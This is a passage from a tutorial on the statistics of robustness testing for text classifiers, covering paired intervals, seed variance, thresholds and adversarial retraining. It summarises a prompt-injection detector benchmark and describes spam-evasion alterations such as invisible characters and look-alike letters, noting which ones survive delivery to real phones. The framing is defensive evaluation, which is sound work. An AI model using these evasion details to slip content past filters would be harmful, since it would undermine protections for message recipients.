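standard error = √(0.293/500) = 0.024

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.7 points, on either side of the 13-point lead, so it runs from 8.3 to 17.7 points.

A team that had only the two accuracies would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of items and combine the two models' standard errors, which gives a wider margin of 5.7 points. Pairing narrows the interval because the models tend to get the same items wrong, so some of the luck in choosing items affects both equally. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty and recommends pairing wherever possible. In the example, separate test sets would need about 730 items each to be as precise as the paired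 comparison.

McNemar's test uses the same table to ask whether the two models could have the same error rate. It ignores the 345 items on which both were right or both were wrong, since these don't favour either model. If the error rates were equal, each of the other 155 items would be like a coin toss. The test statistic, with the usual correction for small samples, is:

χ² = (|110 − 45| − 1)² / (110 + 45) = 64²/155 = 26.4

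If the two models had equal error rates, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would reach 26.4 less than once in a million. When the models disagree on only a few items (a common cut-off is 25), it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability directly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does when it compares two language models on Yiddish.

Significance does not measure how large the difference is, so the interval should be reported too. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) treats a significant result as a sign that two classifiers have different patterns of prediction, but patterns can also differ when the result is not significant. If two models disagreed on 200 items and each was right on 100 of them, McNemar's test would not give a significant result even though their predictions differed a lot.

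Comparing more models raises the chance of a false finding. Six models make 15 pairs, and if the models were equally good and the 15 tests independent, at least one pair would look significant at the 5% level 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore argues for correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the items. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs.

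### Several altered versions of one original

These calculations assume that the items are independent, which they wouldn't be if the 500 altered inputs were five versions each of 100 originals. A model that misclassifies one patient's message will probably misclassify several rewordings of it, so the fifth version adds less information than a new message would.

The interval then depends on how similar the difference scores are among versions of the same original. With five versions of each, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4r, where r is the correlation between those scores:

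| Correlation (r) | Margin around the 13-point lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 8.3 to 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 points | 4.8 to 21.2 |
| 1 | 10.6 points | 2.4 to 23.6 |

In the last row, the five versions always give the same result, so the team effectively has 100 items. Only the LLM is right on 22 of them, and only the encoder is right on 9. McNemar's statistic falls from 26.4 to 4.6, so the LLM's lead is still significant, but only just.

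The team doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller gives a formula for the standard error that allows for grouped items:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over originals of (sum over versions of (d − average d))²)

Here n is the total number of altered inputs. The formula sums the deviations for all versions of one original before squaring, so deviations in the same direction add up, while independent ones tend to cancel out.

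Miller applied the single-model version of this correction to results from Anthropic's models. The corrected standard error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one on MGSM, which contains translations of the same maths questions into many languages, and three times the uncorrected one on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage.

Resampling gives a similar answer without the formula. A program draws 100 originals at random, allowing repeats, takes all five versions of each, and recalculates the lead. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling the paraphrases individually would again treat them as independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions.

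### Training each model several times

Every interval so far describes uncertainty about the items and treats the two models as fixed. But a team that fine-tunes the same encoder again with a different random seed gets a slightly different classifier. Suppose it trains each model five times and measures adversarial accuracy each time:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
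| Encoder | 61% | 55% | 64% | 58% | 66% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 74% | 70% | 77% | 72% | 75% | 73.6% |

The average lead is 12.8 points, close to the original 13. But a team that trained each model only once could have reported a lead anywhere from 4 to 22 points, depending on which two runs it got. More test items wouldn't fix this, because they would only make the scores for those two runs more precise.

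A classifier's results on adversarial tests can vary widely between training seeds even when its accuracy on ordinary test data barely changes. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a DeBERTa encoder with five seeds to detect attacks on LLM applications. Across the seeds, the standard deviation was less than 0.1 points for its score on ordinary test data, but nearly 5 points for its rate of false alarms on deliberately difficult harmless inputs. DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, caught 43.5% of attacks in computer code on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

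Shire and Kim also found a case in which the two kinds of uncertainty led to different conclusions. After a change to DistilBERT's training data, its false-alarm rate on one set of harmless inputs fell by an average of 7.1 points. Resampling the items gave an interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points, well above zero. But the fall varied so much between seeds that a test across the five runs gave a p-value of 0.13, so they treated the improvement as suggestive. That seems right, because the claim was about a training method and each run was one trial of that method.

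An LLM that generates its label by sampling may also answer differently each time, even with fixed weights. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the answers for each item, or using the probability of the correct label if the model gives it directly. Lowering the sampling temperature just to steady the scores is a bad idea because it can change the model's behaviour and may increase the variation between items.

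### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

The LLM was also three points more accurate than the encoder on the originals, so part of its 13-point lead may reflect a better classifier in general and have little to do with altered text. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed *effective robustness* to separate the two:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

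Shifted data are test data that differ from the ordinary kind, such as texts from a new source or altered inputs. A model's accuracy on shifted data can be predicted from its accuracy on ordinary data, using a trend fitted over many models. Taori and colleagues tested 78 standard image classifiers and found that a model's accuracy on the usual ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on a newly collected version.

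The trend is usually close to a straight line after converting each accuracy p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the team tests 40 other fine-tuned classifiers on its 1,000 texts and finds this trend:

logit(adversarial accuracy) = logit(accuracy on originals) − 2

Subtracting 2 from the logit divides the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4. The encoder's 92% accuracy on the originals is equivalent to odds of 11.5 to 1, which fall to about 1.56 to 1, for a predicted adversarial accuracy of 60.9%. The LLM's 95% is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 2.57 to 1, for a predicted accuracy of 72.0%.

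The encoder's effective robustness is therefore 61 − 60.9 = 0.1 points, and the LLM's is 74 − 72.0 = 2 points. The trend predicts about 11 points of the LLM's 13-point lead from the two models' ordinary accuracy. The other two could easily be noise. Users would still benefit from all 13 points, but the team would have little basis for claiming that the LLM is unusually good at handling altered text.

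A change to a model can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, because the predicted accuracy on shifted data falls along with ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy on the shifted data. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that the effective robustness of pretrained image models peaked partway through fine-tuning and then faded. Accuracy on both kinds of data kept rising after the peak, so stopping there would have produced a less accurate classifier.

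The method also works for text, at least for changes of source. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models on questions about Wikipedia articles and on 15 other datasets, including one based on Amazon reviews. Encoders and decoders fine-tuned in the same way followed the same trend, though their pretraining data differed, which can also affect the result. LLMs that were only prompted did better on the other datasets than the trend predicted.

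That study excluded altered inputs by design, and the trend is less reliable for them. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested models on Jia and Liang's paragraphs, which have misleading sentences added. The results still roughly followed a line but scattered more widely around it than results on new sources of text, so a model a few points above such a line may not be unusual.

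The trend can break down completely on items selected because a particular model got them wrong. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that the classifier ResNet-50 mislabelled. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra point on ordinary pictures came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A line fitted to the weaker models would have predicted almost no improvement and given the stronger ones enormous effective robustness. Filtering with a model other than ResNet-50 would have moved the bend in the trend. For text, Phang and colleagues found that changing the filtering model changed how the tested models ranked, so a trend fitted on one filtered set may not hold on another.

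The trend can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when noisy training data is combined with irrelevant or shortcut features, models that are more accurate on ordinary data can be less accurate on shifted data. The first two invented film-review classifiers are an extreme case, since swapping "film" and "movie" reversed their ranking.

Two models are too few to establish a trend. If a team can't test a few dozen comparable models, it should report both accuracies for each model and omit effective robustness.

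### False alarms and thresholds

If a test set contains only attacks, a detector that flags everything will have an adversarial accuracy of 100%. A clinic that tests its triage classifier only on emergencies has the same problem. It should add routine messages with alarming vocabulary, such as a request to move a chest X-ray appointment, along with altered versions of them.

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench around this problem. It tests detectors of prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override an LLM application's instructions. These detectors block whatever they flag, so every false alarm stops a legitimate request. Besides attacks, the benchmark contains 1,472 harmless inputs that resemble them, for example because they discuss computer security. Shire and Kim selected 872 of these by topic from public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves. Two people independently judged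 whether each text in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

Results from two ready-made detectors show why the harmless inputs matter. DeBERTa-PI caught 97.0% of attacks with disguised characters, compared with 90.6% for a detector from ProtectAI, but it also flagged 80% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 22% for ProtectAI's. When Shire and Kim changed the format of harmless texts or padded them, DeBERTa-PI flagged every one.

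Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 and flag an input if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so a team that adjusts it after seeing the adversarial results can improve whichever number it plans to publish. Shire and Kim prevented this by choosing the threshold for each detector they trained on separate validation data, then keeping it fixed for the ordinary test and every difficult set. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with *precision*, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. To compare training runs directly, they also reported results with every threshold set at 0.5.

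At a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned DeBERTa had an F1 score of 98.8% on ordinary test data. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless inputs in that data, but 31% of the look-alikes from public collections. Shire and Kim picked the look-alikes to be difficult, so the 31% doesn't predict the false alarm rate in use, but it does show a weakness that could not be seen from the ordinary F1 score.

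A different threshold would not have solved the problem. The thresholds chosen on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five seeds, but the results barely changed because few inputs scored between those values. In one run, 63% of the look-alikes scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds for all three detectors they trained, and no detector could keep its F1 score at 95% or above while flagging at most 10% of the public look-alikes.

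Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 98 of them but wrongly flags 1.3% of the harmless inputs. It raises about 1,300 false alarms, so only 7% of the inputs it flags are attacks. Shire and Kim calculated the same 7% for their DeBERTa model at this ratio, and 89% if one input in ten were an attack. A test set in which half the inputs are attacks therefore makes precision look far better than it would be in practice.

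Before comparing an encoder with an LLM, a team could set each model's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless validation inputs, say 1%. It would then freeze both thresholds and report how many attacks each model catches and how many false alarms it raises on the altered inputs. If the thresholds aren't set this way, one model may catch more attacks only because its threshold is lower. For this reason, Shire and Kim avoid comparing the detectors they tuned with those they left at their default settings.

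### Separate results for each type of alteration

A single adversarial accuracy depends on how many items of each type the team happened to include. Suppose the 500 altered inputs consist of 250 with typos, 150 with substituted words and 100 with irrelevant padding:

| Alteration | Items | Encoder | LLM | LLM's lead, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 250 | 76% | 96% | 20 ± 5.5 points |
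| Word substitutions | 150 | 50% | 67% | 17 ± 9.3 points |
| Padding | 100 | 40% | 30% | −10 ± 12.2 points |
| All | 500 | 61% | 74% | 13 ± 4.7 points |

Much of the LLM's overall lead comes from typos, which make up half the set. If all three types counted equally, its lead would shrink to 9 points. If padding made up 80% of the set and the other two types 10% each, the encoder would be ahead by 4 points. The result for padding is too imprecise to show that the encoder handles it better, but a spam team that mostly sees padded messages should collect more of them before choosing the LLM.

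*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) similarly argues that a benchmark with mostly easy questions can make two models look nearly tied when they differ clearly on the harder questions its users care about. If a team knows roughly how often each type of alteration occurs in use, it can weight the results by those frequencies. Otherwise, it should treat the overall score as a measure of performance on this particular test set.

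An overall score can also hide opposite kinds of failure. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT had an overall F1 score of 89% on attacks and harmless texts from four specialised fields. It missed more than half the attacks in computer code but raised few false alarms there. In legal text, it caught 99% of attacks but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless inputs. Lowering the threshold might help with code, but it would make the legal results worse.

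### A reporting checklist

- **Items:** the number of originals, the number of altered versions of each, how people checked the labels, and which surrogate model the team used, if any.
- **Counts for each model:** originals right, altered inputs right, and pairs in which both were right. Readers can calculate all three measures from these.
- **Attack success:** the exact definition, the denominator, and the number of attempts per original.
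- **Comparison:** the table of items that both models, one model or neither got right, and the difference with a 95% interval that groups versions of the same original. If there are more than two models, include the correction for multiple comparisons.
- **Training runs:** the number of seeds and the score for each, or at least the average and standard deviation. For an LLM that samples its answers, also give the number of answers per item.
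- **Thresholds:** the value for each model, the data used to choose it, and a statement that it stayed fixed for every test.
- **False alarms:** rates on ordinary harmless inputs, harmless look-alikes and altered harmless inputs, plus precision at the proportion of attacks expected in use.
- **Types of alteration:** the number of items, both models' scores and the interval for each type.
- **Effective robustness, if reported:** the models behind the trend, how widely they scatter around it, and whether any of them helped select the items.
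- **Individual answers:** a file with each model's answer to every item. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) provides item-level scores for all 19 of its models, so readers can recompute every table without running a model.

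## Retraining on the failures and testing again

When a test turns up hundreds of errors, developers usually add altered inputs with correct labels to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat the test. This is called *adversarial training*. It usually raises the score, but it is hard to work out what the classifier has learned.

Suppose the clinic's triage classifier fails on "chest pian". The team swaps neighbouring letters in 2,000 training messages and retrains, and accuracy on new messages with swapped letters rises from 70% to 95%. The classifier may now handle typos of any kind better, or it may have improved only on swapped letters and still fail on "chestpain" or "a tight feeling". The higher accuracy doesn't show which, because the new messages contain the same kind of alteration as the training data. The film-review team had a similar problem when its random split put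 the film-and-movie pattern into both the training set and the test set.

In the simplest version of adversarial training, the team alters the training texts once and then retrains. A more thorough version keeps searching for damaging edits throughout training, because every update to the weights changes which edits do harm. It looks for the weights that minimise this quantity:

average over training texts of (largest loss over all allowed edits to the text)

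For each text, the program searches for the allowed edit that raises the loss most. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the edited text. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that this takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. Even then, the model trains only on the kinds of edit the developers allowed, and an attacker may choose another kind.

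### Spam messages with unfamiliar alterations

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (September 2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues retrained a spam filter on some kinds of alteration and tested it on others. Their dataset has about 67,000 text messages from 2012 to 2024, of which 39% are spam. They set aside 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages for testing and trained on the rest. They then altered 300 of the test spam messages in nine ways.

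Six of the alterations are visible. They insert a space, insert a letter, delete a letter, swap letters, replace a letter with a similar digit or symbol (such as "0" for "o"), or replace a word with a related one. The program applied these only to common spam keywords and did not change web addresses or phone numbers. The other three, meant to escape the reader's notice, insert invisible characters, substitute look-alike letters from other alphabets, or add control characters that make a phone display the stored text in a different order.

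Salman and colleagues also sent altered messages between real phones. The invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact on an Android phone and an iPhone, but the reordering characters did not, so that attack works only in the laboratory. Existing products handled look-alikes badly. Mezo, a spam-filtering app, caught 89.6% of the unaltered spam but only 41.2% of the versions with look-alikes.

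The researchers trained a small BERT model on the ordinary messages, then retrained it in two ways. For one version, they added altered copies of a tenth of the training spam, using every kind of alteration. For the other, they limited the alterations to inserted letters and invisible characters. The table gives the percentage of spam each model caught. The shortfall is the score after training on every kind of alteration minus the score after training on only those two.

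| Alteration | Before retraining | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all kinds | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (in both trainings) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters (in both trainings) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 | −4.1 |
| Inserted spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
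| Similar digits and symbols | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 |
| Replaced words | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 |
| Reordering | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −1.8 |

The shortfall was at most 2.3 points on the five unseen alterations that Salman and colleagues class as similar to inserted letters, compared with 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 for look-alikes. They conclude that robustness carries over well within a family of alterations but poorly to changes in how the characters are encoded. A team that tested only on typos would not have discovered that one look-alike message in five got through.

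The small shortfalls are less impressive than they seem, because BERT already caught 94% to 97% of those five kinds before any retraining, which left little to gain. On inserted spaces, training on two kinds delivered 2.3 of the 4.6 points that full training gained, or half. On look-alikes, it delivered 38.4 of 58.2 points, or about two thirds. A larger share of the benefit therefore carried over to look-alikes, which supposedly belong to a different family. The figure for spaces rests on a handful of messages, so it can't establish that training transfers better to look-alikes, but the evidence for a sharp boundary between families is weak.

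A second problem is that the researchers altered only spam. A model trained this way may learn a new shortcut, treating strange spelling as a sign of spam. The scores are consistent with that. The fully retrained model caught 97.9% of the unaltered spam but 99.5% of the same messages with look-alikes, although disguising a message should make it harder to catch. No one tested the model on legitimate messages with typos or mixed alphabets.

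On unaltered legitimate messages, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82% (from 15 to 41 messages in 5,000). If 5% of incoming messages were spam, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate would rise from about 5% to 14%.

There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. The model had only 28.8 million parameters, and the researchers trained it with one random seed. They tested the fully retrained model on altered messages they had generated earlier, so the scores don't show how well a spammer would do by searching for new alterations that fool it. They say in one place that the retraining sample came from the test set and elsewhere that it came from the training set, though they state that it included none of the 300 messages. Some of their percentages for the altered messages, such as 96.94%, are impossible with exactly 300 messages.

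Salman and colleagues' own remedy is to combine models that split text into tokens differently. They combined the partly retrained BERT with two older types of classifier and flagged a message if any of the three did. This caught 88.6% of the look-alikes, up from 79.7%, but raised the false-alarm rate to 2.94%. Training on look-alikes caught 99.5% with a false-alarm rate of 0.82%, so the combination is mainly useful against alterations that nobody has thought of yet.

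### From typos to synonyms, and from vectors to typos

In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues found less carry-over. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews, offensive tweets and news, with one pass through the ordinary data and four through altered versions. Some models were trained on typos from DeepWordBug, such as "pKorly" for "poorly", and others on TextFooler's synonym swaps. They then attacked each model with TextFooler and PWWS, another program that swaps synonyms.

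Without retraining, the film-review model was 12.2% accurate under attack by PWWS. Training on typos raised this to 19.6%, and training on TextFooler's synonym swaps raised it to 27.5%. Training on four times as many typos still helped less than training on the swaps. Synonym training therefore helped against a different synonym program, but the classifier still got almost three quarters of the attacked reviews wrong. It also lost about three percentage points of accuracy on the original reviews.

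This result suggests that training on typos does little to help a model handle synonym swaps, and it is weaker evidence about realism. Dyrmishi and colleagues present it as a comparison of unrealistic with realistic alterations, partly because a proofreading program filtered out 87% of the successful typos and only 7% of the successful synonym swaps. But people in Morris and colleagues' survey often judged that TextFooler's synonym swaps had changed the meaning, and patients make typos far more often than they write phrases like "faintly executed comedy". Outside text, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic examples fully protected a detector of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) but did little for a malware detector, so carry-over has to be measured in each case.

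A newer method has the same limitation. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combine adversarial training with LoRA and similar techniques, which train only a small number of parameters. Instead of searching for edits to the text, they shift the numbers in each token's vector slightly in the direction that increases the loss:

shift = ε × sign of the gradient

Here ε is a small constant, usually 0.0001. The method requires one extra pass through the model per batch. It works for edits that move the vectors only slightly, but deleting a letter can split a word into different tokens with very different vectors.

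Cohen and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa with 1,000 training examples of a task that classifies the relation between two words. With ordinary LoRA training, accuracy was 60.7% when a letter was missing and 56.8% when two letters were swapped. Shifting the vectors barely helped, giving 60.8% and 57.2%. When they also trained on the most damaging single-character edits, accuracy rose to 65.1% and 62.8%, and results on clean text showed almost no change.

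In another experiment, on a small set of banking questions, Cohen and colleagues report an average gain of 19.6 points from shifting the vectors with LoRA, compared with 0.9 when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, accuracy rose by 23.6 points on clean questions but by only 17 to 19 points on questions with deleted, replaced or swapped words, so the robustness gap widened. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning the task better from very little data. These classifiers were encoders, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fine-tuned LLM would gain or whether the gain depends on model size.

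### Training on questions written to fool a model

People's attempts to fool a model are more varied than a program's edits. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether such attempts make better training data. They recruited 984 workers, of whom 741 wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and the rest checked the questions. They randomly assigned the writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. Every group saw the same passages and received the same base pay, and writers trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each question that did.

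The researchers built three training sets from the passages on which BERT had failed. The first contained the questions that fooled BERT, the second contained random questions by the people trying to fool it, and the third contained random questions from the group that worked without a model. Each passage contributed the same number of questions to all three sets, and each set had about 11,300 questions, so a difference in results couldn't come from the number of questions or the choice of passages. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, then fine-tuned three models ten times each on every set.

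Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial questions. On an existing set written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on standard ones. The pattern mostly reversed on 12 other datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on standard questions. On biomedical questions, for example, it scored 35.1% after standard training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. One of the exceptions was DROP, whose questions people had also written to defeat a model.

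Training only on the failures made BERT's results worse. When trained on random questions from the same writers, BERT scored 30.3% on the biomedical set. The questions that fooled BERT were probably too narrow a sample, with few examples of what it already did well. In the validation data, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was apparently good at dates, so writers seeking a bonus had reason to ask about something else.

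Adding the original training data to each set reduced the disadvantage on some datasets but didn't remove it. The experiment tested question-answering models from 2019 and 2020, so the effect may differ in size for current classifiers. Its design is still worth copying, because Kaushik and colleagues would have seen only the improvement on adversarial sets if they hadn't included the standard questions as a control.

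### A procedure for retraining

1. **Divide the kinds of alteration, as well as the items.** Group alterations by what they do, such as damaging spelling, changing character codes, replacing words or adding irrelevant text. Keep at least one whole group out of training, and keep all versions of an original on the same side. With five groups, a team can train five models, each without a different group, to estimate how a final model trained on all five would handle a sixth.

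2. **Seal a final set.** Someone outside the development team should hold originals and altered inputs that the developers never see, including a kind of alteration missing from the development tests. The team opens this set once, after choosing the model.

3. **Alter every class.** A spam team should misspell legitimate messages too, and a clinic should misspell routine ones. Otherwise the model can treat the alteration as a clue to the label.

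4. **Train a control.** Retrain another copy with the same number of additional unaltered texts and the same settings. Use several seeds for both, since extra data or a lucky run could produce an improvement by itself.

5. **Recheck what worked before.** Measure accuracy on the originals, false alarms on ordinary and altered harmless inputs, and accuracy on contrast sets, in case the model has become overstable.

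6. **Build new items against the retrained model.** Run the attack again with the same originals, limits and label checks, since the old items targeted only the old model's weaknesses.

In this invented result, the headline improvement is 29 points:

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New items, kinds used in training | 61% | 90% |
| Held-out kinds | 58% | 66% |
| Items built against the model being tested | 35% | 41% |
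| Original inputs | 93% | 92% |
| False alarms on harmless inputs | 1% | 3% |

The retraining worked well against the alterations the team already knew about, but it gave much less protection against anything else. It also tripled the number of false alarms, and the team must decide whether the protection is worth that increase.

### How a test set wears out

Developers can overfit to a fixed test set without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a classifier. Suppose a team makes 20 versions, all with a true adversarial accuracy of 70%, and tests each on the same 500 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about two points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average. If the team picks that version, it will report a four-point improvement, but the version's expected accuracy on new items is still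 70%.

With only 100 items, the winner would score about 79%. Real versions of a classifier share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of testing and choosing. Publishing the items adds another risk, since later models may train on them.

A set can also become so easy that it no longer separates good models from better ones. The 2018 paper that introduced GLUE, the collection behind Adversarial GLUE, said that solving it was beyond the methods of the time. Kiela and colleagues note that models reached its ceiling within a year, yet still failed on simple challenge examples. After that, GLUE could no longer measure how much models had improved.

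Kiela and colleagues designed Dynabench to avoid this by renewing the test in rounds, as Adversarial NLI did, with a stronger model to fool each time. The best argument for this comes from the platform's hate-speech project. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote texts meant to fool the model. For about half the entries in the last three rounds, they also made a small edit that reversed the correct label. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models tested in the HateCheck paper. So it improved on more than the project's own items, though HateCheck also consists of deliberately chosen cases and doesn't replace a test on ordinary posts.

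Rounds are expensive. Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 per checked example, compared with roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and the price rises as models become harder to fool. The texts may also drift away from what real users write. Each new model must also be tested on the earlier rounds.

The main objection for comparing models is that scores from different rounds aren't comparable. A fall from 80% to 70% could mean a worse model or harder items. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine-translation researchers already accept this with their yearly test sets, and they propose storing models so that the platform can run old ones on new data. A company can do the same by keeping last year's classifier. If it scores 55% on the new round and its replacement scores 70%, the 15-point difference is a fair comparison on the same items, provided that neither model was used to select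 them.

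## Setting up a fair comparison between a fine-tuned LLM and an encoder

In the invented comparison, the encoder classified 61% of the altered inputs correctly and the fine-tuned LLM 74%. Suppose the encoder has 150 million parameters and the LLM has 8 billion. It is tempting to credit the 13-point lead to size, but two such models usually differ in many other ways:

| Difference | How it could affect accuracy on altered inputs | How to control it |
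|---|---|---|
| Size | A larger model can learn more rare spellings and phrasings | Test several sizes from one family |
| Direction of reading | An encoder can use the words after a typo to interpret it, while a decoder's vector for the typo draws only on what came before | Use a matched encoder and decoder |
| Pretraining data | More text, or more recent text, contains more typos and slang, and perhaps the test items | Use models pretrained on the same data, and write new test items |
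| Tokenizer | The same typo may become two tokens in one model and five in another | Use models that share a tokenizer |
| Fine-tuning method | Training all the weights and training a few can produce different weaknesses | Use the same method for both models, or try both methods on each |
| Output format | Learning to explain a label may teach a model more than learning the label alone | Train both models to produce the same output |
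| Threshold | A model can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything | Match the false-alarm rates on validation data |
| Tuning effort | A badly chosen setting can cost more points than the difference under study | Give both models the same search |
| Input limit | A model that reads only the first 128 tokens misses anything after them | Use the same limit, counted in words or characters |

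### How a misspelling reaches the model

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, usually built from the most frequent strings in a large collection of text. The word "pain" is probably a single token, with a vector that the model has learned from many sentences. The typo "pian" might become "p" and "ian", which seldom have anything to do with pain. Another tokenizer might split it differently, so the same typo can affect one classifier mildly and another severely. A tokenizer built from web pages may even have a token for a common typo such as "teh", while one built from carefully edited text probably doesn't.

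To measure how tokenizers affect robustness, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters that were identical except for their tokenizers. They tested each model on simple multiple-choice questions in original and altered forms, and calculated the share of its original accuracy that it lost. On English questions with typos, look-alike characters and similar noise, the loss ranged from 10% to 19%. A model that started at 90% accuracy would fall to 81% with the smallest loss and 73% with the largest. But the set of questions was small, and ten of the 14 models lost between 14% and 18%.

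Decorative characters, such as letters in circles, did the most damage, removing 53% of the models' accuracy on average. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer converts such characters to ordinary letters before splitting the text. A team could add the same conversion to both of its classifiers, because if only one has it, the comparison partly measures the conversion. The conversion doesn't help with Cyrillic look-alikes, which it leaves unchanged.

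Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than model size. When they trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using the same tokenizer, the average losses were 26%, 26% and 22%. But they note that losses from noise, which includes typos, were less stable across sizes. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) also found that larger LLMs handle typos better, although typos still reduce their performance. An 8B model's lead on typos could therefore come from its size, its tokenizer or both.

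Pretraining can make a model less dependent on one way of splitting words. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), a very small model pretrained on randomly split words correctly answered 41% of questions with keyboard typos, compared with 29% for a model pretrained normally. Its accuracy over the whole test fell by about one point. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, so the gain on typos may be only five answers.

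### Fine-tuning, tuning effort and output format

Teams often train all the weights of a small encoder but only the small set of parameters that LoRA adds to an LLM. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show how this can distort a comparison. They fine-tuned an encoder and a decoder to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Each model had 400 million parameters, and both had the same pretraining data and tokenizer. They scored both models by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe ones.

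When the researchers trained all the weights of both models, the encoder scored 84.6% on ordinary test data and the decoder scored 80.8%. With LoRA, the decoder scored only 78.0%. A team that compared the fully fine-tuned encoder with the LoRA decoder would have reported a 6.6-point lead for the encoder, about 40% of which came from the difference in fine-tuning method.

The difference between the methods depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Alderete and colleagues first used rates from earlier research. When they tried six rates for each method on the encoder and chose the best on validation data, LoRA scored 84.4% on the test set and full fine-tuning scored 84.1%. On the validation data, LoRA had scored 3.4 points lower with its original rate than with its best one, while full fine-tuning had scored only 0.2 points lower. They didn't run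 this search on the decoder, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap between the methods there too.

Altering the inputs can change which fine-tuning method looks better. On the encoder, putting the test prompts in capital letters widened full fine-tuning's lead, as measured with the original rates, by 4.2 points. On the decoder, it moved LoRA from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports mixed results for larger models, with LoRA sometimes lowering robustness and sometimes raising it. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction for the fine-tuning method and has to test the method's effect.

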